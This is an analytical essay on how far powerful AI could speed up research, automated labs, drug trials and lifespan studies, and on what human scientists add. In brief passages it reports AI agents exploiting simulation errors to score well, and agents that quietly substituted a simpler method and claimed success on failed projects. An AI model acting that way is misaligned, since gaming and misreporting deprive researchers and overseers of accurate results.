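This reply is convincing, but it leaves him with a shorter list. For a sufficiently capable AI, the lasting scarcities would be measurements and the authority to act on them. Selection can be hard because the evidence is missing, in which case the scarce resource is physical access, or because people want different things, in which case it is institutional choice. The same is true of much of validation, though checking can also fall behind when AI produces results very quickly.

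Selection does seem scarce with present systems. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which Pal and colleagues ran a hypothesis-generating system for as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding connections among them. He suggests that a test or a fresh start may then be more useful than another round of computing. He also warns that AI might rank every proposal in a programme highly even though they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so he wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could overturn it.

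Some fields, by comparison, need no physical access. In the search for large graphs (networks of points and links), a computer can both propose and check a graph, so the search never has to wait for an instrument. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known graphs for 126 combinations of two properties. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in the table's update log between January and 7 October 2026, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. The records coincide with the arrival of AI-assisted search, though he notes that the earlier history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

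DeBardeleben argues that cheap AI reasoning would make laboratories with rare facilities and protected data more important, and his employer has an interest in that conclusion. But he also accepts that these laboratories would lose their advantage in problems that need only a computer and public information.

### Simulations, instruments and shared data

The AI that Amodei describes could get round some of these limits by making physical research faster or replacing part of it.

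Simulation is the cheapest alternative to an experiment. It already helps researchers study how drugs bind to proteins and whether a new battery material would be stable. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter ideas but not as a full substitute for experiments, because many simulations are crude approximations. AI agents are also good at finding solutions that score well by exploiting a simulation's errors. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) reports that when researchers used AlphaFold 3 to screen protein designs, a substantial proportion of its positive predictions were false.

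A simulation's accuracy also depends on past measurements. Simulations can replace many experiments on systems that scientists already understand well, but they are least reliable for the unfamiliar systems that are likely to produce the most surprising discoveries.

Better instruments could make a larger difference. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so biologists can now collect data they once could not afford. Ding cites Tsuboyama and colleagues, who used a single method to make about 776,000 usable measurements of how stably proteins fold. People invented these methods, but they show how much more one good technique can let experiments measure. This fits Amodei's argument, which relies on new tools of this kind. Large instruments would take longer to help, since even a perfectly designed accelerator would take years to build.

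Researchers often leave failed experiments out of their papers, so other people repeat them. To reduce this waste, Ding proposes a network of laboratories that share every result, including failures. In one case he cites, a model trained on records that included failed reactions recommended conditions that worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions chosen by human experts. That halves the failure rate, but it reduces the attempts needed for each success by only about 12 per cent, because the experts already succeeded most of the time. The benefit could be much larger in fields where most experiments fail.

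### What automated laboratories have achieved

In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. This can save time by making each experiment faster and by reducing the number needed.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of algorithms that choose experiments and found a median sixfold reduction in the number needed to reach a given goal. Most of the studies compared the algorithm with choosing experiments at random, which few competent scientists would do, and many simulated the comparison using old data. The advantage over a good chemist is therefore probably smaller. The reduction tended to be larger when more ingredients or settings could vary, and people may find such searches especially difficult.

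Running fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose a random search needs 600 experiments, an algorithm needs only 100, and each experiment takes a week. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all 600 random experiments at once and finish in a week. The algorithm might take ten weeks, running ten experiments a week, because the results of each batch determine the next. It would still use far less material and equipment, so the laboratory could run more projects.

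When experiments are quick, algorithms can run many rounds of them without this problem. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a laboratory that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, with each reaction in a tiny moving droplet. Scientists had chosen the starting materials and the property to improve.

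The clearest reported saving in elapsed time comes from a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that Sargent and colleagues found a record-performing catalyst in five weeks, using equipment that could test 30 catalysts in two hours. The twelvefold speed-up depends on their estimate that conventional work would have taken 60 weeks. The chemists added their expertise to the algorithm's model as it learned, and *The convergent laboratory* treats this as more important than the automation.

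OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried a larger search in biology. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best published method, which cost $698 a gram.

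Only part of that reduction came from GPT-5. Halfway through, the researchers improved the cell extract and the DNA used in the reactions. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous best method. Performance jumped in the next round, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

The six rounds of reactions took six months. Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so all six rounds would take five days if every plate in a round ran at once. Even if each round needed several batches, the reactions probably accounted for a small part of the six months. The rest included preparing and loading materials, correcting solutions that the robots dispensed badly, and buying chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and presents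 autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. At one round a month, the bottleneck remained, but most of the delay came from work that better automation could plausibly shorten.

A later project by Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one shows why some rounds of experiments are hard to avoid. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the AI system took three days to propose a new reaction and plan how to test it. Robots then ran 384 experiments, which did not produce the expected result because nearly all of them combined two incompatible ingredients. Neither the chemists nor the AI had predicted this. After they replaced one of the ingredients, 37 of the next 96 experiments worked, as did six of the seven in the final round.

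The project took a month, which is fast for finding a reaction that works with a wide range of starting materials. The AI spent only about three days of that month on the initial idea and plan, so doing this part instantly would have saved little time. Extra intelligence would have helped far more by predicting the incompatibility, which could have prevented a failed experiment and saved a whole round.

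Laboratory automation is still uneven. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an AI system called AutoLabs to turn scientists' requests into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the physical robot fully carried out two of the five test experiments. A Chinese system, AutoDNA, did much better on a longer task. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that it used 11,382 instrument operations to write data into DNA and read the data back without error. People still had to restock the chemicals and maintain the machines.

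Most of these successes involved small samples and standard equipment, and many involved reactions that finish within a day. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help less with unique observations, fieldwork and very large facilities. Even if AI made all the thinking in a project instantaneous, the tenfold forecast would require the physical steps to fit into a tenth of the project's original length. Physical steps that now take up 30 per cent of the time would need to become three times faster, which the catalyst search suggests is possible, but those that take up 90 per cent would need to become nine times faster. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, and robots can't make it age faster, so testing whether a drug lengthens its life will take about that long until researchers find a reliable way to predict the result earlier.

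## Medicine, from candidate drug to approved treatment

A new drug has to get through laboratory work, animal tests, trials in people and a government review. Companies need more than 13 years on average to develop one successful drug, according to Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, a review of drug failures since the 1960s. ("NAMs" are new approach methodologies, ways of testing drugs without animals.)

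### The stages and how long they take

*New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, from the American biotechnology trade association BIO, covers the part of this process that involves people. On its figures, a successful drug takes 10.5 years on average from the start of its first trial to approval, and regulators approve 7.9 per cent of the candidates that enter trials. Subtracting 10.5 years from 13 leaves about 2.5 years for everything earlier. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples, and probably low because the total is "more than" 13 years.

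| Stage | Average time | Candidates that pass | Who decides whether the drug goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target finding, molecule design, animal tests | 2.5 years or more | Not counted | The company, then a regulator and an ethics committee |
| Phase I trial | 2.3 years | 52 per cent | The company |
| Phase II trial | 3.6 years | 28.9 per cent | The company |
| Phase III trial | 3.3 years | 57.8 per cent | The company, which chooses whether to apply for approval |
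| Review | 1.3 years | 90.6 per cent | The regulator |

Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to the disease. AI can search genetic data and the literature for targets that people have overlooked, but only experiments can show whether acting on one changes the disease. Chemists then design a molecule that acts on the target. Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, reports that its design software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how molecules bind to proteins. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody outside the company has replicated its results. Researchers still have to make each molecule and test it in cells.

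Next, researchers give the drug to animals to look for toxic effects and estimate a safe first dose for people. AI might predict some of these effects without animals, and it would not need to be perfect to do as well as animal tests. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that these tests identify only 19 per cent of serious side effects in people.

In Phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and see how the body handles it. In Phase II, they give it to patients to find out whether it works and at what dose, and most candidates fail at this stage. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. AI can help choose doses, find eligible patients and pick those most likely to respond. But patients have to agree to take part, and the disease has to progress long enough to show a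 difference between the groups. AI could also prepare the application for approval and help officials check it, though officials remain responsible for the decision.

Estimates of success rates depend on how analysts count. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced more than 21,000 compounds and estimated a rate of 13.8 per cent, well above BIO's 7.9. Estimates of duration agree better. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025, and blames slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between trials. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This rise is weak evidence about AI's effect, since a drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 entered them in about 2015.

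### Three cases

Suppose 100 candidates enter trials every year and each successful one takes exactly the average time. AI could then remove all the time before trials, triple the share of candidates that succeed, or do both.

| | Years from first search to approval | Approvals per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13 | 8 |
| AI removes all the time before trials | 10.5 | 8 |
| AI triples the success rate | 13 | 24 |
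| Both | 10.5 | 24 |

Removing the early work, generously defined to include animal tests, would bring each drug to patients 2.5 years sooner. It wouldn't increase the number of approvals a year unless companies also started more trials. If the early work takes five years, the saving would double, but the 10.5 years of trials and review would remain.

Tripling the success rate brings 16 more drugs a year but doesn't get any of them through trials faster. Patients with a particular disease might still get their first effective drug earlier, because fewer candidates would fail before one succeeded.

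Even with both improvements, a drug that AI designed on the first day of powerful AI would take ten and a half years to reach patients, just outside Amodei's forecast period. Until then, nearly all newly approved drugs would be ones that companies were already developing. Over the first 15 years, regulators would approve about 190 drugs instead of about 119, or 1.6 times as many. Some drugs would move faster than the average, since IQVIA found that a minority of the drugs approved between 2020 and 2024 got through trials years faster than their peers.

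A threefold improvement in success is plausible. Raising the Phase II pass rate from 29 to 87 per cent would alone be enough. Pfizer raised its Phase II rate from 19 to 53 per cent by using biological markers in its assessments, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. But at an 87 per cent pass rate, three times as many drugs would enter Phase III, about 45 a year instead of 15, and companies would have to pay for those trials and find patients for them.

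Early evidence suggests a smaller gain. IQVIA reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drug programmes at emerging companies passed Phase I in the most recent three-year period. If that rate replaced BIO's 52 per cent and later pass rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9 to 11.4 per cent. However, Phase I mainly tests safety, and companies that use AI may choose easier targets.

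Filipova and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of failures to biological causes, such as a drug that harms patients or doesn't work. If AI prevented all of these failures and every rescued drug won approval, about 79 candidates in 100 would succeed, ten times as many as now. This is an upper limit, and the 77 per cent figure is disputed. Several of the researchers work for groups that oppose animal testing or for firms that sell alternatives, and Groenen objected that persistent failure doesn't prove animal tests are to blame. Filipova and colleagues replied in *Six decades of evidence* that they had not proposed a single cause. Neither side has shown how many of the failures better predictions would have prevented.

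History also gives reason for caution. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. This happened even though researchers gained computers, genome sequencing and far better microscopes over the same period.

### Whether drugs that work well need shorter trials

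Amodei expects clinical trials to become much faster. He argues that they are slow in large part because the drugs being tested barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. He thinks a drug with a large, obvious benefit could take about a year from start to finish. With many drugs developed in parallel and a few attempts at each, he thinks medicine could be radically transformed within 5 to 10 years.

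A drug with a larger benefit can be tested in a smaller trial. By a common rule of thumb, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the usual spread in results between patients. The trial needs about 800 patients in all if d is 0.2, but only about 50 if d is 0.8.

If hospitals recruit 40 patients a month and doctors must follow each one for a year, the large trial takes 32 months and the small one a little over 13. A drug four times as effective therefore completes its trial only 2.4 times as fast, not 16 times. Testing for safety can also require more patients than testing for effectiveness. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, doctors need to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug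 works.

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. The vaccines went from first human trial to emergency authorisation in about nine months, with full approval later. They prevented around 95 per cent of symptomatic cases, the kind of large effect he has in mind. But Moderna had chosen the genetic sequence for its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, so design already took almost no time and testing took up nearly all the rest.

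The circumstances were also unusual. More than 70,000 people volunteered for the two main trials, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and the virus was spreading so fast that each trial soon recorded enough cases for its main result, which took fewer than 200. A vaccine against a rare infection, or a drug for a disease that develops over ten years, would have none of these advantages. If approval had come in two months, even participants vaccinated on the first day would have been followed for only about a month after their second dose. Regulators would have had to rely on early signs of immunity or let researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Either might have been justified in a pandemic, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk, which more intelligence would not settle.

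Amodei repeated the one-year estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as a guess about what would happen once AI designed better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this view common but flawed and argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the most significant barrier to progress. As the three cases show, AI-designed drugs would barely reach patients within the forecast period if trials took ten years, but several generations of them could if trials took one year.

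### Amodei's proposals for regulators

By June 2026, Amodei saw regulation as a problem that governments should start solving before powerful AI arrives. He expects AI to greatly increase the number of drug candidates, and warns that without reform this will "simply jam or overload" the system (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). He says a candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline in both the United States and the European Union, partly because the agencies assume that most drugs don't work and may be dangerous.

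That period must include the trials, because on BIO's figures the official review takes only 1.3 years. Instant approval would therefore save little. Most of Amodei's proposals aim instead at the evidence that regulators demand. He wants agencies to set standards now for the AI methods they would accept, so that companies could use each method as soon as it works:

- models of how a drug moves through the body and what it does there
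- predictions of toxicity, in place of tests in several animal species
- better choice of doses, so that trials need to compare fewer of them
- analysis of large data sets to establish which biological markers are reliable
- "synthetic control arms", which use existing data in place of some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo
- surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for a slower outcome such as death

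In a one-year trial with two equal groups, a fully synthetic control arm would halve the number of patients to recruit, but doctors would still have to follow the remaining patients for a year. Surrogate endpoints could save much more time, but they carry the largest risk. In the late 1980s, American researchers tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. This suppression seemed a sensible sign of benefit, but patients who took either of two of the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

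Amodei also asks for more radical forms of accelerated approval for drugs that work very well "out of the blue", while accepting that nobody wants a lot of useless or dangerous medicines. He is stricter about AI itself, and wants governments to be able to block the release of unsafe models. His proposals for medicine seem sensible as preparation, since setting a standard does little harm if the methods never meet it. They would shorten trials only if AI predictions proved accurate, which would have to be checked against results from patients.

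### The delays that AI does not touch

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman thinks that AI companies are automating the wrong part of the work. Searching the literature and forming hypotheses take effort, but they rarely determine how long a biomedical project takes. A grant application takes 12 to 18 months to be funded, if it is funded at all. Researchers then wait for ethics approvals, data agreements between universities, shared instruments and mice with the right genes. Amdahl's law applies here too. If literature review and hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

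His best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. In Blekhman's account, only one of the six parts of its system, the design itself, directly involves AI. To reach 24 hours, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its experimental procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from the AI. This is slightly overstated, because a design step that took a month would have made the 24-hour cycle impossible, but most of the changes were clearly to the other steps.

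Capable's achievement also came entirely before human trials. Even if every company could copy it, the result would be at best the first of the three cases, in which drugs arrive 2.5 years sooner.

Blekhman writes about present AI, used mainly as an assistant, and doesn't deny that AI will eventually transform science. Many of the delays he lists are matters of policy, and he wants universities and funders to shorten them. He suggests that a funding decision within four weeks would save more time than making analysis ten times faster. Amodei also wants institutions to change, so they disagree less about the remedy than about how soon it will come. Powerful AI could write a grant application in minutes, but if every laboratory used it this way, reviewers would have more applications to read.

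### Drugs designed with AI

The furthest advanced of these drugs is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says the company used AI both to identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

The main evidence is a Phase IIa trial in 71 patients in China. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, which cites the published paper, average capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients who took 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is promising because existing drugs for the disease usually only slow the decline.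 But the trial had four groups, so only 18 patients received that dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts for years.

The Phase III trial should settle whether the effect is real. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, give them rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. The first patient received a dose in September, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), and the lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval "under favorable conditions". Approval would then come in 2029 or 2030, about eight years after the first volunteers took the drug. AI may have found the target and the molecule quickly, but the trials have not gone much faster than usual.

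Isomorphic has attracted far more money but does not yet have results in people. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round in November, which brought its total from outside investors to about $7.7 billion. It has received the two largest investments in biotechnology this year (Jensen, 2026, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*). The company reports positive preclinical results and says it is moving its first programmes towards human trials. In August, The Pharma Letter wrote that Isomorphic had not yet given any of its molecules to a person and expected to begin doing so by the end of 2026.

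| Candidate or claim | How far it has got | Data from people |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib pill (Insilico) | Phase III began in 2026 | Yes, a 12-week trial in 71 patients |
| Inhaled rentosertib (Insilico) | Chinese regulators cleared a Phase I trial in April 2026 | None reported for this form |
| 17 molecules (Isomorphic) | Before trials | None reported |
| Treatment for dry macular degeneration (FutureHouse) | Laboratory tests on cells | None for this disease |
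| Possible successor to CRISPR (Anthropic) | Laboratory discovery | None |

The inhaled version is the 13th Insilico programme that regulators have cleared for human trials, according to *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The count of Isomorphic's molecules and the CRISPR claim come from The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

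FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, used an AI system called Robin to find its candidate drug for macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin ranked possible drugs by their scientific rationale and the supporting literature, and people chose which to test. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that researchers had checked this ranking against experts' preferences but not against whether the drugs worked in experiments. The reader suggested testing a few low-ranked drugs alongside the high-ranked ones. This would be a cheap way to find out whether AI improves the choice of candidates. The second of the three cases depends on that improvement.

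### Why a longer lifespan is the hardest prediction to confirm

For most of the cures Amodei predicts, doctors could see within months or years whether patients recovered, but his prediction that the human lifespan will double to 150 would take a lifetime to confirm. The oldest person on record died at 122. Someone aged 110 when powerful AI arrives would be at most 120 ten years later, even if the treatment worked perfectly.

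Researchers could instead look for lower death rates among people who take a drug, but a drug that slows ageing has only a small effect on death rates at first. Among adults, the yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If the risk is 2 per cent at age 70, and a drug halves the speed of ageing so that the risk doubles every 16 years, about 11.8 per cent of untreated people would die within five years, compared with 10.6 per cent of those on the drug. A trial would need about 22,000 people to detect that difference reliably. Following participants for ten years would reduce the number to about 2,300, but would take up the whole forecast period. The oldest participants would then be about 80, so the trial would not show whether the effect lasts to age 150.

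This is why Amodei considers a biological marker of ageing so important. He adds that it must be impossible to improve the marker without slowing ageing itself. Existing candidates include "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements of the body. Insilico says a study published in 2026 found that rentosertib consistently reduced biological age on six such clocks. But a drug that makes sick people healthier could lower these estimates without helping anyone live longer.

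To show that a clock predicts longer life, researchers would have to find drugs that change it and then test whether those drugs also lengthen life. They could do this in mice within two or three years, but in people the first such test would take about as long as the trials the clock was supposed to replace.

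## What human researchers add to a more capable AI

Biologists chose which of Robin's candidate drugs to test, and chemists improved a catalyst search by adding their own knowledge to the algorithm. Those systems needed the help because people were better than AI at important parts of the work. With powerful AI, which would outperform people at nearly all of it, adding a person could still improve the results, but it could also make no difference or make them worse.

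### When a team does better than the machine alone

A person who makes more mistakes than a machine can still correct some of the machine's mistakes. To do so, the person needs information or skills that the machine lacks, so that the two make different mistakes. The person must also know when to overrule the machine.

Suppose an AI judges 100 hypotheses to be true or false and gets 90 right, while a scientist gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 hypotheses, with the scientist right on 7 and the AI right on 27. The team would get 70 right if the scientist overruled the AI in every disagreement, and 97 if she overruled it only when she was right. To improve on the AI's 90, she has to be about four times as likely to overrule it in the disagreements where it is wrong as in those where it is right.

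If the AI got 99 out of 100 answers right, the same scientist could add less than one correct answer per hundred. She would also have to be about 42 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. So as the AI improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct, and the remaining ones are harder to pick out.

Freestyle chess, in which a team may combine people and programs however it likes, offers a precedent. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online freestyle tournament in 2005 with three ordinary computers, against teams that included grandmasters. They had learned which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than strength at chess. But the programs kept improving, and the best now play so far above the human level that a person can rarely improve on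 their moves. Chess also gives people few chances to help because the whole position is on the board, whereas researchers often have information that an AI lacks.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. That shortfall was small but statistically significant, at about 0.23 standard deviations.

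Teams of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Most of the losses came in tasks that required choosing between options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, looked more promising, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure of a gain.

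These results suggest that adding people to powerful AI would often worsen its performance, but they don't apply directly to research. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them a person saw the AI's answer before giving a final one. Very few divided a task so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at, which is how most scientific teams work.

People who can overrule an AI may not notice when they need to, as happened at Mithril Medicine, a small drug company. Its founder was its only full-time member, and it used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories. Anthropic bought the company in July 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026), the team later examined six of Claude's errors and found that at least three had reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. One email asked for too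 little material in each tube, which someone corrected before the filling started. The other two errors concerned production data, and nobody noticed them for more than four days.

In other work, people may have little left to add. The drug developer Enveda had Claude check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. These company figures come from one assessment and don't include the number of false alarms Claude raised. People still spent almost three hours on the check, down from more than 25.

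### AI and scientists on the same research tasks

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars. The models and the humans predicted which features of an academic paper go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title and abstract, and wrote a theory explaining why. They then saw the real pattern and could revise their theories. A score of 1 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than chance.

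| Prediction | Average person | Average AI model | All people pooled | All AI models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The average AI model did at least as well as the average person. It did far better on pairs of features for racial inequality, where there were 78 possible pairs. Neither the models nor the people did much better than chance on pairs for gender inequality.

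Pooling predictions helped people more than it helped AI models. For single features and racial inequality, averaging raised the human score by 0.17 and the AI score by only 0.06. People had a wider range of ideas, so their errors cancelled out more. The human advantage on single features also appeared in groups of equal size, so it was not only due to there being more people. The AI group contained 25 different models, and a million copies of one model would probably gain even less from pooling. That supports the worry that extra copies of an AI would add less to research than extra people would. However, of the three differences between pooled scores in the table, only the one for single features and racial inequality was statistically clear.

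AI models wrote more elaborate theories than people did, and independent raters who did not know the source judged them to be better. But the added complexity was not associated with more accurate predictions, so a scientist who chose between theories by how impressive they looked would defer to AI too often. AI models also revised their theories more readily to fit new evidence, while people changed their minds more selectively, depending on how wrong their earlier predictions had been.

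The study covers one unusual subject, and only 17 of the 73 people had published on racial or gender inequality. The correct answers were correlations in a body of papers, not established causes, so a theory that predicted them badly could still have been a good one.

### What happens when AI works alone

Having AI do research without people is another way to find out what people add. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents try to take four machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper, and three failed. In one of the failures, the agent was supposed to test a new way of planning ahead. It mistook slow training for an error and substituted a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. The agents also declared success when a project had plainly failed.

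The fourth project produced a paper on why one method of detecting attempts to misuse a language model does not work. A conference that required AI first authors accepted it and 47 others from 254 submissions. People contributed more than the AI first authorship suggests. They consulted the researchers whose papers had inspired the ideas about which ones to pursue, stopped most of the failed experiments, and toned down the claims in the final text. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may not share some of their weaknesses.

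In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with newer models. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and a separate budget of computing power to answer each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

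The agents had enough technical skill. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault in their equipment without help, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the original researchers had started with.

But the agents then abandoned those hypotheses after weak tests on small data sets. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. An AI reviewer repeatedly rated their drafts as not good enough and found many of the faults the researchers later found. However, it listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

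A human supervisor who spent ten minutes telling the agent to go back to its best idea and test it properly could have redirected several days of work. This is a guess, since the experiment had no such supervisor, but it fits Anthropic's finding that when a researcher had made a strong choice of next step, its models rarely suggested a better one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his colleague Narayanan had already argued that AI would change the world gradually, so the result suited their views. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should show how quickly these weaknesses are disappearing.

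Two systems described in *Nature* in May 2026 did better, with people doing more of the work. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Scientists gave it a research goal, chose which of its proposals to pursue and tested them in the laboratory. FutureHouse's Robin automated more of the research. Once people had named a disease, it proposed a laboratory test and candidate drugs, analysed the results and suggested the next experiment. People still selected the drugs and carried out the experiments. Neither project compared these human choices with the ones AI would have made alone, so the papers don't show how much human judgement improved the results.

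Anthropic later reduced the human part of the computer work further in a search for small proteins that attach to scorpion toxins. People wrote a prompt and four follow-ups, and outside teams tested 211 of the resulting designs (Anthropic, *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins*, 2026). People still decided which toxins to work on and what a useful protein would have to do.

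### The disputed discovery of an enzyme system

It can be hard to tell how much people contributed to a discovery, even after it has been made. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

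Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA sequences, saw that they resembled a CRISPR array, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. People then ran laboratory experiments, which showed that the virus makes a series of distinct short RNAs from the repeats.

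Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does or whether it could edit genes. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the enzyme was already known, and Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein beside it.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. According to his account in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent application in 2023. His group called them "jumbotrons" and had identified the associated RNA genes more than a year before Anthropic's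 announcement, but had not published this. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes with Claude while using it for coding and writing.

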